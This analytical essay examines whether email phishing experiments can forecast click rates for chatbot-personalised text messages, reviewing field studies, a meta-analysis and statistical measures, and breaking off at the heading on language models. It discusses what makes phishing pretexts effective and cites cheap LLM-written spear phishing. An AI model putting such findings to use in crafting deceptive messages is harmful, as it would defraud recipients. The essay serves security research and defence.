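# Do Phishing Experiments Predict How Often People Click on Personalised, Chatbot-Written Text Messages?

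## The forecast and the five assumptions behind it

Phishing is sending deceptive messages to get the recipient to click a link, log in, reply or install something to the sender's benefit. For example, an email might tell every employee of a university to reset an expiring password and link to a fake login page. The story that justifies the request, here the expiring password, is called the pretext. Most of the research and some official definitions focus on email. The first definition of phishing in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, covers only fraudulent requests by email or on a website. Sommestad and Karlzén's *A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing susceptibility* uses a wider definition that includes any deceitful electronic contact that gets a person to act electronically to their own harm and the deceiver's benefit.

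Spear phishing is phishing with messages personalised to each target, by name, job, interests or recent activity. A chemist might receive an invitation to a conference in her own narrow speciality that mentions her current post. Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues (2022) use the term more loosely in *SoK*, a review of 45 papers on why people fall for phishing, applying it to attacks on a specific group. The difference affects which evidence counts. An email about course registration may suit the students of a college, but it is still a generic message if every student receives the same text. Sommestad and Karlzén class such emails separately, as adapted to a population. Of the 145 measurements they collected, 71 belong to this class and only 17 involved messages adapted to an individual.

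Smishing is phishing by text message, whether through SMS or a phone's messaging app. The FBI's *Smishing Scam Regarding Debt for Road Toll Services* (2024) describes texts that claim the recipient owes a small road toll and link to an imitation of the state's toll service. The bureau had received more than 2,000 complaints since early March of that year. The texts were almost identical, and only the name of the state's toll service depended on who received them.

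Senders have had a good reason to keep messages generic because personalising them takes time. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) had an experienced security researcher write 100 personalised emails by hand, which took seven minutes each. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, did the same work for about $0.03 per email. It is unclear how many more people would click if personalising a text became that cheap.

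### What the forecast compares

The forecast compares the click-through rate (the share of recipients who click the link) of texts personalised by a language model with the rate for generic texts sent to the same kind of people through the same channel. The channel has to match because comparing personalised texts with generic emails would mix the effect of personalisation with any difference between texts and emails.

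Published comparisons often change several things at once. Messages can differ in whether a person or a model wrote them, whether they are personalised, and whether they arrive by email or text. A difference in clicks is evidence about personalisation only if personalisation is the only thing that changed. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) tested the effect of the writer by comparing model-written and human-written phishing emails among roughly 9,000 employees of a large public university. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) compared a model's personalised emails with scam emails from online databases. Those groups differed in writer, pretext and personalisation, so no analysis of the clicks can separate the effects of the three.

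Czybik and colleagues come closest to separating the effect of the writer from the effect of personalisation. They sent some 7,700 university employees one of four kinds of email: generic by a person, generic by a model, personalised by a person or personalised by a model. But the pretext also varied with the personalisation. The generic email written by a person was a password reset and the model's was a survey invitation, while the personalised emails tended to be about conferences, seminars and offers of collaboration. The experiment used only emails, so it didn't test whether the channel affects clicking.

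### Observed clicks and intended clicks

In a field experiment, researchers send simulated phishing to people in their ordinary surroundings and record what they do. Recipients should not know at the time that they are taking part. Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz (2006), in *Designing Ethical Phishing Experiments*, argue that people who know of a test are more alert than usual, and they cite a quiz in which people misjudged nearly half of the legitimate emails. Employers may insist on some warning anyway; Czybik and colleagues had to brief the staff a week before the first message, though without giving dates. Field experiments also need many recipients, because most people do not click and each person supplies very little data. Spam filters, office hours and vigilant IT departments also affect the results in ways that researchers cannot fully control.

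A role-play study lets researchers try many versions of a message under controlled conditions, but it doesn't test people in their real inboxes. In *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018), 425 people recruited online played an office worker, looked at screenshots of five emails, one of them phishing, and picked from a list what they would do with each. It is unclear whether role-play underestimates or overestimates how often people fall for phishing. Participants may be more careful than usual because they are in a study or, as Zhuo and colleagues point out, less careful because nothing of their own is at stake. The project therefore also included a field test, in which the researchers recruited another 488 people, let them believe that a short paid survey was over, and ten days later sent a phishing email to the real inboxes of those whose mail settings allowed tracking.

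Surveys are even less direct evidence of behaviour, because they measure intended clicks, meaning participants' statements that they would click. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) told 180 working adults in the United States that the emails they were shown were simulated phishing, then asked them to choose between opening the link, investigating, deleting and reporting. No link was live, and the researchers state that click intention "is not observed clicking". They had an ethical reason for using a survey, since a field experiment would have meant sending deceptive messages that name real coworkers into workplaces. Such results can help to rank messages, but they are a poor guide to how many people would click. Sommestad and Karlzén make a similar point about laboratory experiments, whose findings they trust least on the absolute size of an effect.

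### Why the base changes the rate

A click-through rate depends on whether clicks are divided by messages sent, delivered or read. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 simulated campaigns at a large research university, with a total of 192,840 emails. Employees clicked in 12.5% of cases. They opened 35% of the emails in campaigns that tracked opening, and submitted credentials in 3% of cases where that outcome applied. If the opening rate had been the same in every campaign, the clicks would amount to more than a third of the emails opened. Both click rates would be accurate, but the higher one would sound more alarming.

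Whether click rates are calculated per message sent or per message delivered can also bias a comparison between two kinds of message. Czybik and colleagues collected addresses from the web and could not check beforehand which still worked. Of the model-personalised emails, 96.0% arrived, against 80.1% of the model's generic ones. If recipients had clicked equally often on both, the personalised emails would still have shown a rate about a fifth higher per message sent. The researchers say they divide clicks by delivered emails, but the 10.0% they report for model-personalised emails is 330 clicks out of 3,310 sent. Out of the 3,177 delivered, it would be 10.4%. The difference is small here, but a forecast that took one rate per message sent and the other per message delivered would count the difference in delivery as part of the effect of personalisation.

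Of the 48 papers that Sommestad and Karlzén reviewed, only ten fully checked whether the emails arrived and only five whether anyone read them. Email researchers can often detect reading with an invisible image that loads when the message is opened, but a plain SMS carries only text, so the practical base for a text message click rate is the number of messages delivered.

### Three ways to state the effect

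Suppose 40 of the 1,000 people who receive a generic text click (4%), and 80 of 1,000 similar people who receive a personalised text click (8%). The percentage-point difference is one rate minus the other, which is 4 points. The relative risk is the rate in one condition divided by the rate in the comparison condition, which is 8% / 4% = 2. The odds ratio is the odds in one condition divided by the odds in the comparison condition, where odds are the number of people who click divided by the number who do not. The odds are 80/920 for the personalised text and 40/960 for the generic one, so the odds ratio is about 2.09.

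All of these describe the same 120 clicks. They part company when somebody carries the result to a setting with another base rate, the base rate being the click-through rate of the generic message. If 20% of people clicked on the generic text, the forecast for the personalised one would depend on which measure stays constant:

| Measure held constant | Value in the example | Forecast at a base rate of 20% |
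|---|---|---|
| Percentage-point difference | 4 points | 24% |
| Odds ratio | 2.09 | 34% |
| Relative risk | 2.0 | 40% |

The original counts give no reason to prefer one row over another. The relative risk is the easiest to understand, but it cannot stay constant at every base rate, because doubling a rate above 50% would mean more clicks than recipients. The odds ratio can stay constant at any base rate, but readers tend to mistake it for a relative risk. The resulting error is small when clicks are rare but large when they are common. For example, click rates of 30% and 60% give a relative risk of 2 and an odds ratio of 3.5. The distinction also matters when reading the sources, because Francia and colleagues report the change in the odds of an intended click, whereas Czybik and colleagues compare click rates directly.

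### The five assumptions

An experiment that randomly assigned phone users to receive a generic or a model-personalised text and counted the clicks could answer most of the question. But *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (Pritom, Sanjari and colleagues, 2026) found little real-world testing in research on how people respond to SMS phishing, so a forecast has to rely on evidence from email. Applying that evidence to texts requires five assumptions. If the first is false, there is no effect to carry over. If a later one is only partly true, the size of the forecast effect may change but not its direction.

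1. Personalisation raises clicks in email. The evidence to look for is a field experiment that assigns people from one population at random to a generic or a personalised email, with the same pretext and the same apparent sender. A gap that recurs across several such experiments would support the assumption, and a gap that disappears once the pretext is held fixed would break it. The best-known contrast, 72% against 16%, does not settle the matter, because it compares an email that seemed to come from someone the recipient knew with one from a stranger. That is social context, the use of the target's relationships, and it leaves open what a job title or a research interest does without them.

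2. Language models reproduce that effect. A test needs model-personalised emails beside generic ones, and preferably emails personalised by a person as a benchmark. High click rates alone would not be enough, since a model might write a persuasive generic message and gain nothing from the personal details. It might even lose by them: Czybik and colleagues noticed that their models sometimes blended people with similar names into one profile, and a wrong detail can give a message away. Results on this point also age quickly. The same researchers used open models on their own machines, without extensive tuning, and regard their estimate as a conservative lower bound.

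3. The effect survives the move to text messages. Faklaris (2024), in *Mitigating Smishing*, lists reasons for doubt, among them small screens, fewer clues about the sender and the habit of answering a phone at once. These could change how often people click on any text, personalised or not, and a new base rate would not by itself break the assumption. What would break it is a different ratio. The cleanest test would send generic and personalised versions by both channels to people drawn from one pool, and then compare the relative risk by text with the relative risk by email.

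4. The effect survives a change of population. At least 80 of the 145 measurements that Sommestad and Karlzén gathered come from universities, and Faklaris warns of a similar reliance on students and online gig workers in studies of phone users. Support would come from the same pair of messages producing a similar relative risk among, say, students, warehouse staff and pensioners; a group in which personal details made no difference, or put people off, would count against it. Personalisation also needs raw material. Czybik and colleagues found public information linked to the addresses of 4,010 out of 7,741 employees, and only those people could receive a personalised email. A list of phone numbers might lead to less information, or to information about different people.

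5. Clicks in experiments stand for clicks in real campaigns. Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz set a strict standard here: an experiment is accurate if its designers can argue that its success rate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on that of a real attack. Few field experiments could pass. Czybik and colleagues, for example, had the university's spam filter let their messages through, which raises the number of clicks per message sent, and warned the staff in advance, which probably lowers it. Records of real campaigns that showed a similar ratio between personalised and generic messages would support the assumption. Filters are one way it could fail, because thousands of identical texts may be easier to block than thousands of different ones, and personalised texts would then have an advantage in real campaigns that no experiment with an open filter can measure.

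## Messages that seem to come from a friend: the Social Phishing experiment

The 72% and 16% figures come from an experiment on Indiana University students in April 2005. In *Social Phishing*, Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues (2005) wanted to measure how much an attacker gains by posing as one of the target's friends. The paper appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in 2007 and was one of the journal's most downloaded that year, according to Indiana University's *Social Phishing* page.

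### How the experiment worked

To work out who knew whom, the researchers used simple programs to collect public pages from social network sites, which gave them a database of tens of thousands of relationships. They matched the names against the university's address book because their ethics approval covered only its students. Targets had to be between 18 and 24 and to have stated their age or date of birth online. The researchers chose them by the amount and quality of the information they had made public about themselves, aiming for a sample of typical phishing victims rather than typical students.

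In the social group, 487 students received an email that seemed to come from a friend. In the control group, 94 students received the same message from an invented person with a university email address. The link led to a page that asked for the student's university username and password, though its web address clearly did not belong to the university. The university's login service checked the passwords, so the researchers did not have to store them. The ethics committee waived the usual consent requirement because a warning would have spoiled the result. Afterwards, the participants received an email explaining the experiment.

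An attack counted as successful only if the student clicked the link and then entered a valid username and password, so 72% is not a click-through rate. Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz, describing the same experiment, report that more than 80% of the social group followed the link. They give no such figure for the control group, so the ratio of the two groups' click rates is unknown. It would be about 5 if everyone in the control group who clicked also logged in, but only 2.7 if 30% of the control group clicked and about half of those stopped at the login page.

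### Results

The attack succeeded with 349 of 487 students in the social group (71.7%) and 15 of 94 in the control group (16.0%). Wilson's method, which suits small groups, gives 95% confidence intervals of 67.5% to 75.5% for the social group and 9.9% to 24.7% for the control group, almost the same as those in the paper.

The relative risk is 71.7 / 16.0, or about 4.5. Its confidence interval is easiest to calculate on a logarithmic scale, where the standard error is

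√(1/349 − 1/487 + 1/15 − 1/94) ≈ 0.238

Dividing and multiplying 4.5 by e^(1.96 × 0.238), which is about 1.6, gives an interval from 2.8 to 7.2. The small control group accounts for 99% of the variance. The breakdown by year of study shows the same weakness. Success in the social group varied only from 68% among final-year students to 76% among first-years, but in the control group it was 5% among final-year students and 26% among second-years. The ratio is therefore nearly 14 for final-year students and less than 3 for second-years, although neither group's success rate differed significantly by year.

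Students' field of study made more difference. Among science students, 77 of 96 logged in when the email seemed to come from a friend, and none of 17 did when it came from the stranger. Technology students were the most resistant, with 36% logging in when the email seemed to come from a friend.

Women in the social group were more likely to log in than men (77% against 65%). Jagatic and colleagues conclude that the attack worked better when the apparent sender was of the opposite sex, but the evidence for this comes almost entirely from the men. They logged in 68% of the time when the message seemed to come from a woman and 53% when it seemed to come from a man. For women the rates were 78% with a male sender and 76% with a female one, a difference too small to mean much.

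All the messages arrived within three minutes on a Thursday afternoon, and 70% of the successful logins came in the first 12 hours. Students who logged in saw a false notice that the server was overloaded and they should try again later. Many did, and a few visited the site more than 80 times.

A third group of 260 students should have received a message that appeared to be forwarded by a friend from a circle of friends. Because of a coding error, each message instead went to the person it named as its original author. Of these students, 139 (53%) still logged in. The result has no proper comparison group, but it suggests that familiar names can get people to act on a message that makes little sense.

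The researchers then opened an anonymous blog, which drew 440 posts in three days, most of them supportive. The support centre received 30 complaints, or 1.7% of the 1,731 participants, who included 810 people whose addresses the researchers had forged. Some critics called the experiment unethical or illegal and wanted the researchers dismissed. Nobody who posted admitted falling for the message, which is a reason to distrust surveys that ask people whether they have ever been phished. Many students were convinced that someone had broken into their email accounts. They did not know how easily a stranger could forge a sender's address, or that their lists of friends were public.

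### Social context and tailored content

Both groups received the same text, and only the apparent sender differed. The text did not use the student's interests, courses or recent activity, so the experiment measures the effect of social context, not of tailored content (details about the recipient in the message).

A full test of sender and tailoring would need four groups, with generic and tailored messages each sent from both a stranger and a friend. Jagatic and colleagues had only the two groups with generic messages. A chatbot that rewrites a message for each recipient changes the wording but not the sender. The whole benefit in 2005 came from forging a friend's address, and an attacker with only a chatbot would have had none of it. The factor of 4.5 therefore does not estimate the effect of using a language model, and it applies to text messages only if a text can imitate a known sender.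 People do care who a text appears to be from. In *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), 17 of 25 participants gave an unfamiliar or inconsistent sender as a reason for suspicion.

A message can also mention someone the target knows without pretending to come from them. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, participants said they would click on 47% of the emails in which a named sender mentioned a real coworker, compared with 35% of other emails from a named person and 31% of emails from a department or other entity. However, the researchers left the type of sender to the model instead of assigning it at random. Every email that mentioned a coworker came from the condition in which the model was also given the participant's job title, responsibilities and a shared project, so these extra details may explain part of the gap.

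The effects of social context and tailored content may also overlap. The interviewees in *Falling for Phishing* (2021) tended to trust emails that seemed to come from people they knew, sometimes without looking at the rest of the message, so tailoring the text may add little once the sender looks familiar. This would fit a result from *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models*, in which emails from a supervisor's supposedly hijacked account were among the most effective, and the model's versions did about as well as the human ones. Multiplying 4.5 by a further factor for tailoring would be unjustified without evidence that the two effects are independent.

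### A username on an auction site

Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz tested a much weaker personal detail later in 2005. Their subjects used an auction site, which they identify as eBay in *Real-World Phishing Experiments*. The users received what looked like a routine shipping question from another member. eBay put the recipient's name and username in such messages and told its users that this showed a message was genuine. The researchers included these details in one version and left them out of another.

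Leaving out the name did not lower the observed response rate. Of the users who received the version with the name, 15% (±4 points) logged in and replied, compared with 19% (±5 points) for the version without it. If these are treated as separate samples, the effect of including the name could be anywhere from an increase of about 2 points to a decrease of about 10. The link's appearance seems to have mattered more, since only 7% to 11% responded to messages that included the name but had a suspicious-looking link.

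The design has several weaknesses. Every user received every version over several days, and the wording of the question changed between rounds, so the results mix the effect of the name with the effect of the question. The researchers had collected most of the pairs of usernames and email addresses automatically and could not be sure they were all correct. Some people may have received a message with somebody else's name, which would have made the named version look less effective than it was. Adding a username also personalises a message very little. The experiment is good evidence that a greeting alone does little, but it doesn't show what happens when the whole pretext fits the recipient's work or interests.

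### Which objections threaten the ratio

An objection to the 2005 experiment can concern the two groups' absolute response rates, the ratio of those rates, or both. Anything that multiplies both rates by the same factor changes the rates but not the ratio.

The single campus and narrow age range mainly affect the rates. Young people who publish a lot about themselves may log in more readily whoever the sender is. The ratio would be distorted only if they also responded unusually often to friends, which is possible because the researchers found them through their friendships. Messages that don't seem to come from a friend can also get high rates. Jagatic and colleagues cite a study at the West Point military academy in which 80% of 400 cadets followed a link from a fictitious colonel.

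The stranger who wrote to the control group had an address at the recipients' own university, which may have lowered the ratio. Jagatic and colleagues suggest that this address, together with the university's name in the link, may explain why as many as 16% logged in. Their slides show that they had planned for a success rate of 5% to 10%. If a sender from outside the university had persuaded only 8%, the ratio would have been 9. Even an invented sender can benefit from some social context. Benenson, Gassmann and Landwirth sent more than 1,200 students a link to supposed party pictures from a person who did not exist. Their paper *Unpacking Spear Phishing Susceptibility*, whose abstract Schneier (2017) quotes in *Spear Phishing Attacks*, reports that 20% of email recipients clicked. Of the people who explained why they had clicked, on email or on Facebook, 16% thought they might know the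 sender.

*Social Phishing* also does not say that the researchers assigned students to the two groups at random. The groups had similar shares of science students (18% of the control group and 20% of the social group), but they could have differed in ways that nobody reported. Contact between the students may also have lowered the 72%. Unlike the control group, whose email came from a stranger, the social group could check with the friends whose addresses the researchers had forged. Some recipients alerted those friends, and warnings could have spread while the experiment was still running.

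Both the rates and the ratio depend on students' email habits in 2005, so they may not hold today. A friend's name worked so well partly because students took the sender's address as proof of who had written. Anything that weakens this belief, such as training or software that flags forged addresses, should reduce responses to a supposed friend more than responses to a stranger. Soon after the experiment, Indiana University started warning its students that phishing could seem to come from friends. Considering this factor alone, the ratio of 4.5 is more likely to be too high than too low for people who have since learned to doubt the sender's address.

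### Later experiments with a known sender

The closest later test found a much smaller effect in the same direction. In *Which Phish Get Caught* (2011), 595 students at a large public university in the eastern United States filled in a survey and believed that the study was over. Two weeks later, they received a very short email with a link. The researchers randomly assigned each student an email from either a person they had dealt with when signing up or an unknown researcher at another university. Half of the students clicked when they knew the sender (136 of 272), compared with 34% when they did not (110 of 323), a relative risk of 1.5 (95% interval 1.2 to 1.8). The journal version, *Which phish get caught* (Moody, Galletta and Dunn, 2017), also reports a significant effect of a known sender. The 2011 paper found no significant difference between men and women, so the gap between them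 at Indiana may not be general.

In *Abusing Phone Numbers and Cross-Application Features for Crafting Targeted Attacks* (2015), Gupta, Gupta and colleagues used role-play instead of real messages. Participants imagined being a WhatsApp user and said what they would do with a message from an unknown number. When the message used a friend's name, 72 of 104 people (69%) said they would click or reply, compared with 37 of 107 (35%) for a generic message. This comparison overstates the effect of the friend's name, because people in that group saw two suspicious messages and counted as vulnerable if they fell for either. For each message on its own, the figure was 63 of 104 (61%). It was 54% for a message that used only the recipient's own name, so the friend's name added little.

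| Experiment | Known sender | Outcome | Known sender | Comparison | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagatic and colleagues | Friend | Valid login | 72% | 16% | 4.5 (2.8–7.2) |
| *Which Phish Get Caught* | Contact from the study | Click | 50% | 34% | 1.5 (1.2–1.8) |
| Gupta and colleagues | Friend's name, unknown number | Stated click or reply | 61% | 35% | 1.8 (1.3–2.4) |

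The other two experiments found an effect in the same direction but of a different size. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because the interval for the Indiana experiment does not overlap with either of theirs. The most obvious explanation is the sender. A person who once signed a student up for a study is much less familiar than a friend, and a friend's name from an unknown number is less convincing than a friend's email address. The experiments also measured different outcomes, and some people who click on a stranger's link will stop when it asks for a password. Finally, a ratio of 4.5 is impossible at a base rate of 34%. Neither of the other experiments repeated the Indiana design with real friends and a larger control group, so the ratio of 4.5 still comes from a single experiment.

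Records of real attacks are another reason not to use 72% as a forecast. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (2019) examined phishing from 154 hijacked accounts, most of it sent to large numbers of people. The median success rate was one newly hijacked account for every 542 colleagues targeted. This is probably an underestimate, because the method counted victims only if their accounts went on to send phishing too. It is also a much narrower measure than logins. The attackers had a real colleague's address and could have searched the mailbox for personal details, but only 7% of the incidents contained targeted content.

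## What tailoring the content adds in email

The attackers who took over those accounts rarely tailored their messages. It is unclear how much they would have gained by doing so, partly because researchers use the word "targeted" for very different emails. Burda (2024), in *Let the weakest link fail, but gracefully*, reviewed 169 papers on attacks that deceive people and found no common scale for how targeted a message is. Burda classed the messages in one experiment as generic, although the researchers who ran it had described them as individually targeted.

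### Four grades of personalisation

The simplest kind of personalisation is a name in the greeting. The sender needs a list of names, and the rest of the text is the same for everyone.

A message can also fit a group, as an email about course registration fits students. The sender only needs to know where they study.

Fitting a message to one person's job or interests takes research into that person. Sommestad and Karlzén found in 2019 that experimenters had largely overlooked this kind of tailoring. Most had instead changed the language, the apparent sender or the greeting.

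Finally, a message can coincide with something the recipient is expecting. In one experiment that Sommestad and Karlzén describe, an email about a missed call was more believable to people who had missed one than to people who knew they had not. In another, researchers emailed military cadets about grades at the end of a semester and concluded that the timing was key. *Unpacking Spear Phishing Susceptibility* reports that curiosity was the most common reason students gave for clicking on a link to party pictures (34%), followed by the message fitting what they expected. A sender who knows the target's calendar can time a message to match it, but an email about a missed call that goes to thousands of people will also reach some who have just missed one.

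### The average effect before chatbots

Across the 48 papers in Sommestad and Karlzén's meta-analysis, an average of 21% of recipients did what the researchers were measuring, such as clicking a link or entering a password (95% interval 19% to 24%). The average was 17% for generic emails, 21% for emails adapted to a population and 17% for emails adapted to an individual, which suggests that adapting an email to an individual does not make it more effective than a generic one.

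However, these averages come from studies with different people and pretexts. Comparing averages across studies also makes strangers look more convincing than trusted senders (36% against 20%), the opposite of what happened when researchers changed only the sender. Comparing more similar studies doesn't solve the problem. Among measurements of link clicks at universities, with a trusted sender and recipients who had already been trained or tested, the average was 32% for generic emails and 13% for individually adapted ones. Each figure is the average of only four measurements from two studies, so a single unusual pretext could have produced the gap.

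A better comparison uses pairs of measurements from the same study that differ in one condition, with the others kept roughly constant. Sommestad and Karlzén found 13 pairs that differed in how adapted the email was, with a combined sample of 46,297. Recipients were 1.5 times as likely to fall for the more adapted email as for the less adapted one (95% interval 1.1 to 2.0).

This estimate is the best summary of the early experiments, but it does not isolate the effect of the message's content. Many of the adaptations concerned the sender, and Sommestad and Karlzén also count the *Social Phishing* contrast between a friend and a stranger as adaptation. The 1.5 therefore partly reflects social context, and the effect of content alone could be smaller. It could also be larger for messages based on detailed research into each person, because few experiments tested such messages.

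The quality of the studies is another reason for caution. Only eight of the 48 papers clearly described a control group, and none described registering its design in advance. If researchers were less likely to publish experiments in which personalisation made no difference, the average would be too high.

### What an I² of 99.2% means

Sommestad and Karlzén report an I² of 99.2% for the susceptibility rates. I² is the share of the variation between results that goes beyond what chance in sampling would produce. To calculate it, analysts take each result's squared distance from the average, give more weight to the precise results, and add everything up. The total is called Q. If all the studies were measuring the same underlying rate, Q would be about equal to the number of results minus one, known as the degrees of freedom (df). The formula is

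I² = (Q − df) / Q

An I² of 99.2% means that almost all of the variation between the rates comes from real differences in the emails, the recipients, the circumstances or the way researchers measured the outcome. Q is 125 times its degrees of freedom, which is the value expected from chance alone.

I² does not measure how far apart the results are, because it also depends on sample size. Suppose one campaign has a click rate of 10% and another 12%. With 100 recipients in each, I² is zero, because chance could easily explain the gap. With 10,000 in each, it is about 95%. Some phishing experiments are large enough for this to matter, but their results also differ widely in absolute terms. When Sommestad and Karlzén grouped the measurements by setting, sender, training, adaptation and requested action, the groups' average rates ranged from 4% to 68%.

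The narrow interval around the 21% therefore describes the average of past experiments and is a poor guide to the rate in the next campaign. The I² of 99.2% is for the rates, and the paper gives none for the relative risk of 1.5. A ratio calculated within each study can vary less from study to study than the rates themselves, because a careless workforce or a weak spam filter raises both rates.

### Experiments with a personalised opening

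*Spear phishing in organisations explained* (2017) reports the clearest positive result. The researchers emailed 593 employees to ask for personal information, and a random half received a version with a personalised opening. Of that half, 29% provided the information, compared with 19% of those who received the general version. If the two groups were equal in size, the relative risk is 1.5, with a 95% interval of about 1.1 to 2.1. *UT researcher attacks colleagues* (2017), a University of Twente news item about Jan-Willem Bullée's doctoral research there, describes a personalised email as 50% more effective.

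A later experiment did not find the same effect. In *Testing the effectiveness of tailored phishing techniques in industry and academia* (2020), Burda, Chotza and colleagues sent one email each to 747 employees of a European university and a large consultancy. The email posed as an administrative request about planned leave, a pretext developed with each employer's security staff. The researchers randomly assigned people to nine versions, two of which differed only in whether the greeting used the recipient's first name. They measured whether people submitted a username and password on an imitation of the employer's login page.

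| Group | With first name | Without first name | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 8 of 44 (18%) | 6 of 44 (14%) | 1.3 (0.5–3.5) |
| Consultancy | 11 of 39 (28%) | 14 of 39 (36%) | 0.8 (0.4–1.5) |
| Both | 19 of 83 (23%) | 20 of 83 (24%) | 0.95 (0.55–1.65) |

The combined interval includes both no effect and the relative risk of 1.5 from the earlier experiment, so the two results do not contradict each other. Burda and colleagues had too few people in each group to distinguish between these possibilities. About 24% of people fell for the version without a name. At that rate, they would have needed about 225 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a relative risk of 1.5.

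A first name may also have added little here because every version already fitted the recipient's employer. The experiment therefore measures what a first name adds to an email that is convincing without it. At the consultancy, a first name may even have looked wrong. Among senior staff, 3 of 16 submitted their details when the email used their first name, compared with 7 of 16 when it didn't. Burda's suggestion that some organisations do not use first names in official messages is plausible, though the numbers are tiny.

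Another of the nine versions mentioned a fictitious staff meeting in the recipient's department. At the university, 7 of 44 people submitted their details, compared with 5 of 44 for the basic email. At the consultancy, 8 of 39 did, compared with 14 of 39. Neither difference is significant at the 95% level. Still, extra detail gives recipients more to check, and getting it wrong could make an email less effective than leaving it out.

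These results and the 2005 auction-site experiment, in which including the recipient's name and username did not make the emails more effective, together suggest that a personal greeting has at most a modest effect.

### How much depends on the pretext

Sommestad and Karlzén also compared 39 pairs of emails with different pretexts, and the better pretext had a relative risk of 5.9 (95% interval 4.3 to 7.9). This figure is not comparable with the one for adaptation, so the two don't show that the pretext matters about four times as much.

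For each pair of pretexts, Sommestad and Karlzén divided the higher observed click rate by the lower one, so the ratio could never be less than 1. Suppose a delivery notice gets four times as many clicks as a survey in one study and a quarter as many in another. Neither is better on average, and the delivery notice's ratios of 4 and 1/4 cancel out. Dividing the higher rate by the lower one in both studies instead gives an average of 4. Chance also inflates the ratio. If two equally convincing emails each go to 100 people and the true click rate is 10%, the higher observed rate will typically be about 1.4 times the lower one.

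In the adaptation comparison, the researchers knew beforehand which email was more adapted, so the cases where adaptation backfired lowered the average. The 5.9 measures how widely pretexts differ, not how much a sender would gain by choosing the more promising pretext in advance.

Even so, the differences are too large to be mainly chance. In one experiment that Sommestad and Karlzén cite, 0.3% of recipients fell for a credit-card pretext and 37% fell for one about course registration. According to Hydari and colleagues' summary of the same experiment, it involved 7,225 undergraduates and eight conditions, and the average click rate was 13.3%. The most successful emails dealt with matters that concerned students in general.

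More recent evidence from hospitals supports this. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed ten simulated phishing emails sent to more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health over eight months in 2023. Only 1% to 2% of recipients clicked in the least successful emails, while over 30% clicked in the most successful. By comparison, training people who had clicked reduced the average failure rate by only 2%. The hospital randomly assigned employees to groups that received different emails in the same month, but some of the ten emails went out in different months, so timing may explain part of the difference in click rates.

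Other features of a phishing email matter as well as its story. In *Phishing Susceptibility and the (In-)Effectiveness of Common Anti-Phishing Interventions*, Tolsdorf, Langer and Lo Iacono (2025) sent 12 emails to staff at a German university hospital with 7,044 email accounts. They used a Plackett-Burman design, which combines features such as timing, tone and presentation so that a few emails can give a separate estimate for each feature. No single feature raised the probability of risky behaviour by more than 6.7 percentage points across all staff. Yet among emails with the same story, the share of people who interacted with the fake login prompt ranged from 18% to 40%. These are probably shares of a smaller group than everyone who was sent the emails, because the researchers estimate that only 6.5% of staff would interact with the prompt in the first 12 hours. The design also does not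 cleanly separate the effect of one feature from the joint effect of two others, so some combinations could have strong effects even though the estimates for single features are small.

Rating emails in advance would make pretexts easier to compare. The NIST Phish Scale rates how difficult a phishing email is to detect, partly by how well its premise fits the audience. Canham, Dawkins and Jacobs (2024), in *Not All Victims Are Created Equal*, found that the scale's scores closely matched click rates at a university. This supports the idea that relevance to the audience matters, but the study used only four phishing emails, which random scores would put in the right order one time in 24.

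### Is it the personalisation or the pretext?

Because pretexts differ so much, researchers can easily mistake the effect of a better story for the effect of personalisation. Suppose that 4% of people click on a generic email about a password, 10% on a generic invitation to a conference, and 12% on the same invitation with the recipient's name and speciality. Comparing only the first email with the last would give a relative risk of 3. The personal details account for a factor of only 1.2, and the change of pretext accounts for the other factor of 2.5. The pretext is a confounder, something that changes along with personalisation and affects clicks by itself.

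Company phishing tests often have this problem. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* and other work on simulated campaigns use emails with many different stories. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) covers more than 13,000 simulated emails over 12 months and records each template's urgency, authority, emotional appeal and whether it was personalised. Comparing the personalised templates with the others would also mean comparing their stories.

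Some of the pairs behind the relative risk of 1.5 may have the same problem, because their other conditions were only roughly constant. If the more adapted emails also had better stories, part of the 1.5 is due to the stories.

Researchers can separate the two effects by writing an adapted and an unadapted version of each story and comparing the two. Such an experiment has to be large. If people clicked on 10% of the unadapted emails, about 700 emails of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting a relative risk of 1.5. Detecting a relative risk of 1.2 would take about 3,800 of each.

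However, controlling for the pretext in this way may remove what makes tailoring work. An attacker who knows that a target is a chemist can add the target's speciality to a standard email, but can also choose a pretext that would make sense to a chemist and not to an accountant. In the second case, the personal information leads to the better pretext, so an analysis that holds the pretext constant will miss the benefit. Researchers should therefore control for the pretext if they want to know what personal details add to a fixed story, but not if they want to know what an attacker gains from having those details.

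The better a single story already suits everyone, the less a sender can gain by choosing one for each person. Suppose a generic email is relevant to half of its recipients, and that 10% of those people click but only 2% of the rest do. The overall rate is 6%. Finding an equally relevant story for every recipient would raise it to 10%, a relative risk of about 1.7. If the generic story were relevant to 80% of recipients, the relative risk could not exceed 1 / 0.8 = 1.25, even if nobody else clicked. An email about course registration at a university leaves little room for improvement, while a generic email to a mixed list of strangers may leave a lot. The limit would be higher if personal information helped the sender find stories that work better than the generic one even for the people it suits.

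Researchers could test tailoring directly by preparing a tailored email for each participant, then randomly sending half of them their own email and the other half an email prepared for somebody else, with only the name changed. Both groups would receive the same range of stories, so a difference in clicks would measure the effect of matching the story to the person. A third group could receive the best single generic email, to test whether matching gets more clicks than a good story that suits most people. The experiments by Bullée and by Burda and colleagues could not make either comparison, because they changed details within a fixed request.

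## Whether language models reproduce the effect in email

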